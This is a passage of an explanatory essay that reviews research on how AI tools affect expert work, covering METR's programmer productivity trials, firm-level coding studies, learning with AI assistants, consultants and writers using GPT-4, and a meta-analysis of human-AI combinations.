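Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five of them. Some of that evidence comes from 84 hours of usable screen recordings. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible on the screen.

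The programmers spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI code and 4% waiting for the AI. On a task that took 119 minutes instead of 100, that is roughly 11 minutes of checking and cleanup and 5 of waiting. Waiting therefore explains at most a small part of the slowdown, and Becker and colleagues list it among the causes with unclear effects.

The evidence on unreliable suggestions is stronger. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted the result and wrote the solution himself.

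Rejecting bad advice protects an expert's accuracy, but she has to spend time reading it first. These developers rejected most of what the AI offered and were still slower than they were without it.

Familiarity with the code also seems to have mattered. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers rated as familiar and on those they could do from memory. AI saves programmers from looking things up, but someone who has worked on a project for five years has less to look up. AI could help a great deal on unfamiliar work. One developer, using a feature of the version-control software Git for the first time, thought he would have needed three more hours without AI.

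The evidence that project size mattered comes mostly from what developers said. They said the AI edited unrelated parts of the code, or didn't take into account that a particular line had to stay to support older versions. This explanation is plausible, but the trial had no small, new projects for comparison.

None of these explanations is secure on its own, because 246 tasks are too few to divide into many groups. Becker and colleagues did find evidence against some obvious objections. Developers who normally used a similar editor were also slowed down, so unfamiliar software wasn't the cause, and the models were up to date at the time.

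### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, and many now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an unreliable measure of how AI was affecting developers' productivity by then.

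The table compares the estimates from METR (2026) with those from the first trial. A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread, and some secondary accounts have reversed its meaning.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
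| Follow-up, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The follow-up again compared assisted with unaided experts. Both of its estimates suggest augmentation, but both intervals include no effect. The evidence that the effect has changed since the first trial is somewhat stronger. If the two studies were independent, a difference as large as that between +19% and −18% would occur by chance about one time in forty. But six of the original developers didn't return, and the pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour.

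The larger problem is which tasks the experiment included. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take her two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. Using it on all ten would reduce her total from 20 hours to 14, or by 30%.

She knows, however, that any task she submits has an even chance of being assigned to the group without AI, so she holds back three of the four tasks where AI would help most and submits the other seven. On those seven, AI cuts the total time from 14 hours to 12.5, or by about 11%. The assignment is still random and the 11% is correct for the tasks she submitted, but it greatly understates how much time AI saves her across all her work.

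Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks in this way. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. If the developers AI helps most refuse to take part, that has the same effect on the average across developers. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the longest tasks, the remaining ones made unaided work look faster than it was.

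METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. I agree, but developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help, and their expectations in the first trial were wrong on average. Holding those tasks back biased the estimates substantially only if developers could still tell which tasks AI would help with most.

The first trial also had this problem to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. Some of the original 19% slowdown may therefore come from the choice of tasks.

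### More code and longer reviews

Studies of whole companies avoid the problem of individual refusals. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 firms covering January 2021 to March 2026. They compared changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes at firms that had not yet adopted it or never did. The study therefore compares assisted teams with unaided ones, but the firms were not randomly assigned to adopt AI.

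After firms adopted coding agents, their programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that a colleague reviews. But Chen and Stratton found that the numbers of finished tasks and finished projects rose only slightly, and the increases could have been due to chance. Their results rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. They also found no sign that the tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a real gain.

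Much of the extra code was held up in review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This suggests that some of the extra code was worse, although colleagues may also have read AI code more suspiciously. Either way, the time a programmer saves can become extra work for a colleague, which a trial that times only the programmer may miss. METR's first trial counted the time developers spent on changes after review, but not the reviewers' time.

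Another study of developers, by the economist Mert Demirer and colleagues, also found that the gains from AI shrank between writing code and releasing software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%. Developers released more apps, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match.

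### What these trials can no longer measure

At the leading AI companies, agents now write most of the code, and engineers spend more of their time directing the agents and reviewing their work. A trial like METR's is difficult to run there because people would refuse to take part, and because the hours spent on each task can't be measured when an engineer may start one agent and work on something else while it runs.

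An experienced programmer with AI tools also chooses different tasks. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who divides an eight-hour day between four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. When AI halves the time for a pull request, she does four documents and eight pull requests.

Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, which makes her 33% more productive. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, rather than eight, so by that measure she is 50% more productive. The increase in the value of her work lies between the two. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises by 41%.

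The three figures differ more when the speedup is larger. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, they are 67%, 200% and 124%. METR calls a task that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". For example, a dashboard that would once have taken a week counts as a huge time saving, even if nobody much needed it. The ordering also assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task, and the developers in the first trial didn't.

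For some new work, it hardly makes sense to compare developers' performance with and without AI, because they could not or would not have done the work unaided. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of what AI lets developers do, found that 36.9% of what they reported had previously been beyond them or impractical. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated how much engineering effort the output of OpenAI's Codex represents. It treats its figures as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

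Researchers can instead compare a company with its own past. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team spent 11 weeks examining data from Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The published version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had it removed.

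That result is good evidence that AI now helps a leading laboratory as a whole. It doesn't show what any engineer would achieve unaided, or whether the agents would do better with less human involvement. None of the programming studies here compared agents with more and less human involvement on the same tasks, so they provide little evidence about where the second crossover lies. Comparisons with unaided work may also be getting less reliable, if programmers are losing skill as the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have.

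### Practice, better models and the J-curve

The shift from slower to faster might have come from better models or from developers learning to use them. The first trial offers little evidence that learning was the cause. Developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and those who had used it before were slowed down about as much as the rest.

The returning developers seemed to gain more in the follow-up than the new ones, as we would expect if practice helped. But the intervals overlap widely, and by late 2025 the new developers had probably used AI a lot too. The models and tools had also changed a great deal. The participant who described holding back tasks was struck by how much more capable the models had become within months.

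Better models therefore look like a larger cause than practice, though the missing tasks make it impossible to say how much each contributed. Practice may still matter more with agents than it did with the tools of early 2025. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional developers, concludes that working with AI is a learnable skill that senior developers don't reliably have.

A company's productivity can also fall and then rise because of how it reorganises, even if neither the model nor the staff improve. Economists call this the *productivity J-curve*. A firm that adopts a new technology first pays to change its equipment, procedures and staffing, so productivity dips. Once the new arrangements work, productivity rises above where it started, so the graph looks like a J.

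McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for this pattern in US manufacturing, using Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021. They scored how much each plant used AI. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher were 1.33% less productive, after adjusting for many other differences between plants.

A second method, meant to isolate the effect of AI, gave a loss of about 44%. McElheran and colleagues apply that figure only to businesses on the borderline of adopting AI, and don't consider it typical. The two numbers are so far apart that I would trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

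Plants that used AI held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, which is direct evidence of disruption. At older plants, about half of the productivity loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well. Early adopters later grew faster. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021.

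The later gains are less certain than the early losses. They were measured only in businesses that survived, so any that adopted AI and failed are missing. McElheran and colleagues didn't know exactly when each plant had adopted AI and couldn't tell when the gains began. The plants also used AI to predict things like demand and product defects, years before coding agents existed. The researchers compared businesses that used more AI with those that used less, so their results may not apply to an expert deciding whether to accept a suggestion.

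The software firms in Chen and Stratton's data could be near the bottom of a J-curve because they have yet to reorganise reviewing. If so, they could get more from their current agents by changing who reviews what. But a better model that wrote cleaner code would also shorten reviews, so a rise in output after an upgrade wouldn't show whether the model or the reorganisation was responsible. A firm that changes its tools every few months may also have to reorganise again before the gains from the last reorganisation have made up for the disruption.

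### Learning a new library with AI

Only someone who understands an agent's code can review it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether programmers still learn when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. All 52 participants used Python at least once a week, and more than half had coded for seven years or more, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once.

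The researchers randomly gave half of the participants an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using the Trio library. They then took a 27-point quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that people who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not. The difference was statistically significant and largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which was probably good practice.

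AI didn't save a significant amount of time on average either. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for it. But it did help people finish. All 26 participants with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

Both groups took the quiz unaided, so the trial measures what people learned rather than how well experts perform with assistance. It doesn't test for deskilling, because none of the participants had any skill with Trio beforehand.

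Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
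| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The last three groups did about as well as people without AI, or better. The 86% average comes from only two people, so it doesn't justify recommending that method over the others. More importantly, participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked why the code works may simply have been keener to learn and might have scored well in any group. A trial that assigned people to ask for explanations would test whether asking itself helps.

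*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar split among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programming. Signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to teams for elite programming contests. Here too, the stronger programmers may have used AI differently, or they might have improved anyway.

The participants in Shen and Tamkin's trial took the quiz immediately, so the results don't show how much either group would remember a month later. The trial also used a chatbot, which at least made participants think about what to ask. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, because users don't need to ask them as many questions. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a later user study, found that coding agents made people more productive but left them with a poorer understanding of the code.

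## Writers and consultants: better drafts, worse judgment

Readers have to judge a press release or strategy memo for themselves because, unlike code, it can't be run to see whether it works, and they can mistake fluent prose for sound reasoning. In 2023, management consultants using GPT-4 did better work on one assignment than colleagues without it, but on another their advice was worse, even though it was better written.

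### A new shoe and three clothing brands

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 758 early-career consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Everyone first did one assignment without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do a similar one without AI, with GPT-4, which was the strongest model available at the time, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. The firm told supervisors who the top performers were, so the consultants had good reason to try.

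About half of them invented a shoe for a neglected market. They answered 18 questions, from listing ten ideas to writing a press release, and graders scored the answers from 1 to 10.

The other half advised the head of a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. They had to recommend one brand to invest in, using a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed which brand was the best choice. The researchers tested the case beforehand to make sure GPT-4 would struggle with it unless a consultant guided it carefully.

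| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: average quality | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: time to reach the last question | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Brands: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brands: time taken | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Brands: persuasiveness and coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Every figure compares assisted with unaided experts. GPT-4 helped the consultants on the shoe project but hurt them on the brand case. The 19% drop reported in the paper's abstract is a drop of 19 percentage points. In relative terms, assisted consultants gave the correct answer about 23% less often than unaided consultants.

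On the shoe project, consultants who had done poorly on the first assignment improved more than those who had done well, though both groups improved. That comparison may exaggerate the difference, since some of the low scorers had probably just had a bad first attempt.

The prompting guide seems to have made consultants do worse on the brand case. Those who had it gave the right answer about 11 percentage points less often than those with GPT-4 alone, although chance could explain that gap. Perhaps learning to get better drafts from GPT-4 also made them trust its conclusions more.

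### Why the wrong answers were hard to catch

The graders who scored the brand memos for persuasiveness and coherence didn't know which brand was right. Without AI, correct memos averaged 6.0 and wrong ones 5.3, so a memo's score was a slight clue to whether it was correct. With AI, both kinds averaged about 7. A manager who judged memos by persuasiveness and coherence would therefore have preferred a typical wrong memo written with GPT-4 to a typical correct one written without it. These averages are rough, since only about 20 of the consultants without AI got the case wrong.

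The consultants had a similar problem with GPT-4's drafts. They would have gone back to the interviews if an argument had been confused, but had less reason to when it was clear. Unlike the graders, they had the evidence in front of them, and most still reached the right answer.

The 19-point loss comes from a single case that the researchers designed to be hard for GPT-4, much as the planted errors in the mammography experiment were meant to mislead radiologists. The loss therefore doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants in their ordinary work. The researchers also didn't report how often GPT-4 alone got the case right. If GPT-4 was nearly always wrong, the assisted consultants did better than the AI but worse than colleagues who didn't use it, which would put the brand case below both crossovers.

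### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between what AI can and can't do well a *jagged frontier*. Two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant may lie on opposite sides of it, so she can't simply trust AI with easy work and take over when the work becomes difficult. The brand case and the shoe project were meant to be about equally complex, and both called for analysis and persuasive writing.

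As a result, good experience with AI can be a poor guide to when to trust it. A consultant who has just received an excellent press release from GPT-4 has some reason to trust its next answer, even if it can't handle the next question. Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that people are especially likely to rely too much on AI when it performs very well on neighbouring tasks.

The frontier has moved a long way since 2023. In METR's trials, AI measurably slowed programmers down at first, but about a year later it probably sped them up. A current model would very likely solve the brand case. But the consulting experiment tested only GPT-4, so it can't show which other consulting tasks now fall within the frontier.

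Better models don't necessarily make the frontier smoother. Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote the AI developer Andrej Karpathy, who argues that models improve sharply in areas where a computer can check their answers during training. If so, they should advance faster in mathematics and programming than in deciding what a client ought to do. As the frontier moves, people can also end up relying on AI too little. A consultant who learned in 2023 not to trust GPT-4 with a case like this might keep rejecting good advice from later models.

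### Professionals who handed in ChatGPT's draft

AI help has produced large gains on simpler writing tasks, but the people using it seem to have added little of their own. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals in early 2023, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their job, such as a press release or a delicate email. After the first task, half of them signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second. People in the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used AI.

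Access to ChatGPT cut the average time from 27 minutes to 16 and raised the average grade by 18%. People with low grades on the first task gained one to two points on a seven-point scale. People with high grades kept them and finished about ten minutes sooner. Noy and Zhang compared people with the same first grade, with and without ChatGPT, so the larger gain among weaker writers wasn't just a rebound from an unlucky first grade.

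A third of the people offered ChatGPT said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Another 53% said they had edited it, but on average they were active for only 3.3 minutes after pasting it in. Much of the editing was minor, such as filling in a placeholder. People who spent longer editing didn't get higher grades, and ChatGPT users as a whole scored no higher than unedited ChatGPT output.

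This is augmentation without complementarity, meaning that people do better with the AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone. It also helps explain why ChatGPT narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers, since people who hand in similar ChatGPT text will tend to get similar grades.

Noy and Zhang chose tasks that didn't require exact facts or knowledge of a particular company. In a follow-up survey two weeks later, about a third of the people who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it was no use to them, mostly because it lacked that kind of knowledge. One described using real-time information to tailor writing to particular customers. A professional's contribution probably matters more in such work, and deleting a false claim from a fluent draft could matter more than anything the graders scored.

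### Better stories that resemble each other

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some had no AI, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some for up to five. Each idea was three sentences long, and the participants wrote the stories themselves. Another 600 people rated the stories.

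With up to five ideas available, writers produced stories that readers rated 8% more novel and 9% more useful. A useful story was one that suited its audience and was likely to make a publishable book. Doshi and Hauser had also measured each writer's creativity by asking for ten words with meanings as different as possible. The least creative writers' stories improved by about 11% in novelty and usefulness, and by as much as 27% in how well written they were. The most creative writers' ratings stayed about the same. But even these writers were not professionals, and the word test measures only a small part of what makes a good novelist.

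The stories written with AI ideas were also more alike. Similarity rose by less than one point on a 100-point scale, but the unaided stories' scores spanned only about eight points. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma because each writer benefits from using AI, while readers as a group get less variety.

The loss of variety can be much larger when AI does the writing. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one contributor planned each story, the next drafted it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. Readers rated the all-AI stories more creative than the all-human ones, with averages of 5.10 and 4.35 out of 7. But the all-AI stories were more alike. On a measure of how much stories written from the same prompt differed in meaning, they scored 0.19, compared with 0.53 for the all-human stories.

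In two AI chains, for example, the story came to be about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. Human chains from the same prompt went in quite different directions. People revising the story more often cut or changed parts of the plot, while the AI mostly reworded or elaborated what was already there.

Li and colleagues then put a person into one role in an otherwise automated chain. Variety barely increased, to 0.21, when people only reviewed the drafts. It reached 0.36 when they wrote the plan and 0.40 when they made the revisions. Creativity stayed near the all-AI level when people planned. Average creativity was the lowest of the four, at 4.54, when people revised, although the differences between roles weren't statistically reliable.

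By the usual definition, human planning didn't achieve complementarity on either measure, because all-AI chains were about as creative and all-human chains were more varied. An editor who wanted a balance of creativity and variety might still prefer stories planned by people. However, the contributors were online recruits and the AI was GPT-4 Turbo, so a professional's plan or a newer model could change the results.

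Other studies find a similar loss of variety. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, the more of the creative work people left to AI, the more their stories moved from personal experience towards fantasy, mystery and science fiction. In the randomised trial behind *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays by heavy AI users clustered together, while essays by people who only asked AI for advice looked more like unaided work. Using a different model from everyone else may not help much, because research cited in *Narrative Flattening* (2026) shows that different models independently reuse the same narrative moves.

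### Trained writers against AI

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the best comparison of professionals with AI. The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Readers then chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which. The 28 writers also served as expert judges, but never of their own work.

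In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), the experts chose human writing in 83% of comparisons when the models had only instructions and examples to work from. General readers with college degrees preferred the AI's writing overall, choosing it 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on the complete works of individual authors. Experts now preferred the AI passage in about 60% of comparisons, and general readers preferred its writing quality in about 70%. Fine-tuning had removed many of the clichés and other habits that the experts had disliked. Fine-tuning the model and generating enough text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author.

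Imitation may suit AI unusually well. The fine-tuned model had been trained on everything an author had published, while the human writers had to set aside the voices they had spent years developing. It is also much easier to sustain an imitation for a short passage than for a novel. Still, the models were GPT-4o and others from 2024, so a fine-tuned model may do better now.

The experiment compared unaided experts with the AI alone, so it can't show whether the same writers would have done better with AI or could have improved on the fine-tuned model's passages.

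Studies in which professionals did use AI are smaller. *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (2025) asked experts in user experience (how people interact with software) and people without that training to write short descriptions of how someone might use a program. Some in each group had an AI writing assistant. An expert with the assistant wrote the best-rated text, but the study couldn't establish that the assistant improved overall quality.

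In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), two television journalists made six short news videos with an AI scriptwriting tool over four weeks. They said they had to edit about half of its scripts. The researchers traced nine of the 14 problems identified in the finished videos, including unnecessary dialogue and too few facts, to the AI. The study had no videos made without AI for comparison, so we can't tell whether the journalists would have made fewer mistakes alone.

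On this evidence, AI help has mostly saved skilled people time without changing the quality of their writing. The consultants' shoe project is an exception, since even the stronger half improved. The clearest loss came on the brand case, where the writing had to support a decision. Pooled results from many experiments show the same contrast.

### Whose judgment decides?

Graders disagree about writing much more than pathologists disagree about a clear biopsy. Noy and Zhang had three people grade each text, and any two graders' scores correlated at 0.44 on average. At that level, the average score from three graders would correlate at only about 0.70 with the average from another three. An experiment with hundreds of texts can still detect a large gain over unaided work, but it may miss a small difference between assisted writers and AI alone, which researchers need to measure to find the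 second crossover.

The problem remains when people are asked to rank texts. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), readers compared versions of AI-written paragraphs, including some edited by professional writers. They struggled to rank four versions, especially to tell the second-best from the third, so the researchers showed them only three.

More graders would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't settle which readers matter. In the experiment with trained writers, experts agreed moderately about the quality of prompted AI and human passages, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while general readers scored 0.08. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that the experts talked about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and how particular devices worked, while general readers mostly mentioned clarity, flow and whether a passage was easy to follow.

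Before fine-tuning, AI had already overtaken trained writers for one audience but was far behind them for the other. A company writing product descriptions might reasonably care about the first audience, and a literary magazine about the second.

Even the experts' standards may change. After learning that they had preferred AI passages, many of the writers Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed lost confidence in their own taste, and some began to define good writing by the process and intention behind it. A reader who adopts that standard might reject a passage she had preferred before learning that AI wrote it.

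Specialist graders sometimes agree with non-specialists. Three experts in shoe design regraded the consultants' answers from Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study and found slightly larger benefits from GPT-4 than the original graders had. This makes it less likely that graders who knew little about shoes had mistaken polished language for good work. But both groups scored each consultant's work separately, so their scores couldn't reflect any loss of variety across consultants.

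A story is worth less to a reader who has just read three others with the same plot, while a correct diagnosis helps a patient just as much if every other doctor would have made it. Suppose a magazine editor compares submissions two at a time and always picks the better one. If AI stories are usually a little better, she may fill an issue with ten of them and find that four are about a scientist's lost daughter. Although each choice was reasonable, the issue is worse than one with a few weaker but more original stories.

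The second crossover could therefore come earlier for someone who needs one good story than for someone who needs ten. To find it, researchers would need scores on the same assignments for professionals using AI and for the AI alone. They would also have to decide in advance who the readers are and whether those readers will judge single texts or a collection.

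## What 106 experiments show when pooled

Each experiment so far covers a few tasks, and their results conflict. AI helped doctors with kidney cases, slowed experienced programmers down and made little difference to the average radiologist reading chest X-rays. A *meta-analysis* pools many experiments to estimate the average effect and to look for what makes it larger or smaller. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI.

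A search for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 found 5,126. The meta-analysis included 74 of them, which described 106 experiments. Every experiment had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. Many experiments tested several set-ups or measured more than one outcome, so the 106 produced 370 results. The participants included doctors and students, but many were crowdworkers.

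### Better than people alone, worse than the better partner

The researchers used *Hedges' g* to compare accuracy, error and quality on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If people's test scores typically vary by 10 points around the average, a 5-point difference between two groups' averages is a *g* of 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

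On average across the experiments, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 74% of unaided people. But they performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The "better of the two" is sometimes the human. The combinations averaged 0.30 higher than the AI alone, although the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the study, reports that human-AI teams didn't surpass AI working alone. Readers could easily take this to mean that AI alone usually did better, which the average doesn't show.

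The result depends heavily on which partner was stronger.

| Better alone | Results | Combination against the human alone | Combination against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 121 | +0.40 | +0.46 |
| AI | 249 | +0.74 | −0.54 |

In the first row, both columns compare the combination with the same unaided people, so the figures should match. They differ only because of how the statistical model pools the data. A separate model for those 121 results gives 0.39 in both columns.

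The AI was the stronger partner in about two-thirds of the results. If the human had been stronger in that share instead, a simple weighted average would show a gain of about 0.13. The overall figure of −0.23 therefore reflects the tasks researchers chose, and applying it to a workplace without first finding out whether the human or the AI is better there would be a mistake.

The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people chose from a set of options or gave a number, people and AI together did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. In creation tasks, such as summarising social media posts or making images, they did 0.19 better. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks was not, and only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks.

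Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes ideas, which people supply, with routine filling-in, which AI does well. But the AI may also have been the weaker partner in many of these tasks. In their supplement, combinations beat the AI alone by 1.07 in creation tasks and people alone by only 0.52. If the AI's weakness explains the gain, the gain could vanish once the AI writes better than its user. This explanation fits Noy and Zhang's experiment, in which professionals using ChatGPT scored no higher than its unedited text.

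### Fake reviews and bird images

The hotel-review and bird experiments in the first section come from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). Each condition had 25 workers, who each judged 30 items.

The AI scored 73% on both tasks. On the hotel reviews, workers scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help. If the workers' own mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, one would be right and the other wrong on about 48% of reviews. To reach 69%, workers would have had to choose the right answer in about 60% of those disagreements. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right in nearly 70% of them.

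On the bird images, where workers scored 81% alone, the same calculation gives disagreements with the AI on 36% of images. To score 90% with the AI's help, workers had to choose the right answer in about 86% of those disagreements, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own answer. So they could usually tell whether they or the AI was right, rather than just relying on the more accurate of the two.

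This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that skilled people know when to trust themselves. But a wrong label on a bird may be easier to spot than a fake review, which is written to pass as real. Cabrera and colleagues note that how much it helps to warn people about an AI's weak spots depends on how obvious its failures are and whether people can correct them. An expert could score high unaided and still be unable to check the AI's answer when the two disagree.

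The researchers also told workers that the AI was 90% accurate, but it scored only 73% because a third of the items came from groups on which it did much worse. This gave the workers a reason to trust it too much, which makes their 90% score on birds more impressive.

### How often AI made people worse

The medical studies mostly fit the second row of the first table. On prostate scans, brain tumours and kidney cases, the AI did better than the experts, and experts using AI did better than experts alone but worse than the AI alone. Experts' average performance usually doesn't fall when they use AI, but wherever the AI is stronger than the experts, experts using it commonly do worse than the AI alone.

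The results varied widely enough that it wasn't rare for AI to make people worse. Vaccaro and colleagues' supplement estimates how much the true effects differ. If those effects follow a bell curve, AI made people worse in roughly one comparison in six. The share is about one in ten where the AI was better than the human, and nearly three in ten where the human was better.

Human-AI combinations did better on average than either partner alone when the human was the stronger of the two. But a weaker AI gives more bad advice, and a stronger human needs less help. The clothing-brand case and METR's first trial with programmers are probably examples of this, since both gave skilled people an AI that struggled with the task.

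Complementarity wasn't rare. In 140 of 315 accuracy results from decision tasks, people and AI together were more accurate than either alone, although some of those gains must be due to luck.

### Does the finding hold up?

If journals reject small studies with disappointing results, the small studies that remain will show larger effects than the big ones. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern in the comparison with people alone, but not in the comparison with the better partner. The average benefit of 0.64 over people alone is therefore probably too high, and impairment may be more common than one in six. The shortfall of 0.23 against the better partner looks more reliable, and it stayed between 0.19 and 0.28 when any single experiment or paper was removed.

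The number of crowdworkers is a less serious problem than it appears. Experts and non-experts both fell short of the better partner by 0.23. Crowdworkers fell short by 0.29 and everyone else by 0.14, a difference that could be due to chance. But these groups did different tasks, so the figures don't show how an expert and a novice would compare on the same task. The supplement attributes 235 results to experts, but only 206 came from people who weren't crowdworkers, so its labels for experts and non-experts may be swapped.

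The experiments mostly tested simple decisions, which is a more serious limitation. The shortfall was 0.53 when people gave a yes-or-no answer and 0.81 when they gave a number. When they chose among several categories, the combination of person and AI was 0.11 ahead, though that could be due to chance. In 65 of the 370 results, researchers only simulated the AI, as in the mammography experiment.

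The person also made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe all of them:

- Lee and colleagues (2021) had physical therapists give an AI feedback about a patient's movements before it made the assessment. The therapists were right 75% of the time alone, the AI 87% and the combination 93%.
- Hemmer and colleagues (2023) built an AI that classified images itself when it expected to do better than a person, and passed on the rest. It scored 75% alone, people scored 67% and the combination 84%.
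- Lai and colleagues (2022) had people edit an AI's summaries. These scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI's own summaries and 5.8 for those that people wrote from scratch.

The second experiment used routing and achieved complementarity even though the AI was stronger than the humans. The third showed an impairment. Three experiments are far too few to conclude that dividing the work is better, but they show that the usual shortfall can be avoided.

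Another objection, raised by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, is that most of the experiments came before the leading language models, so the averages may not describe work with current systems. The shortfall also shrank, from 0.56 for studies published in 2020 to 0.47 for 2021, and the combinations roughly matched the better partner in 2022 and 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that there was no overall effect in either direction in those two years.

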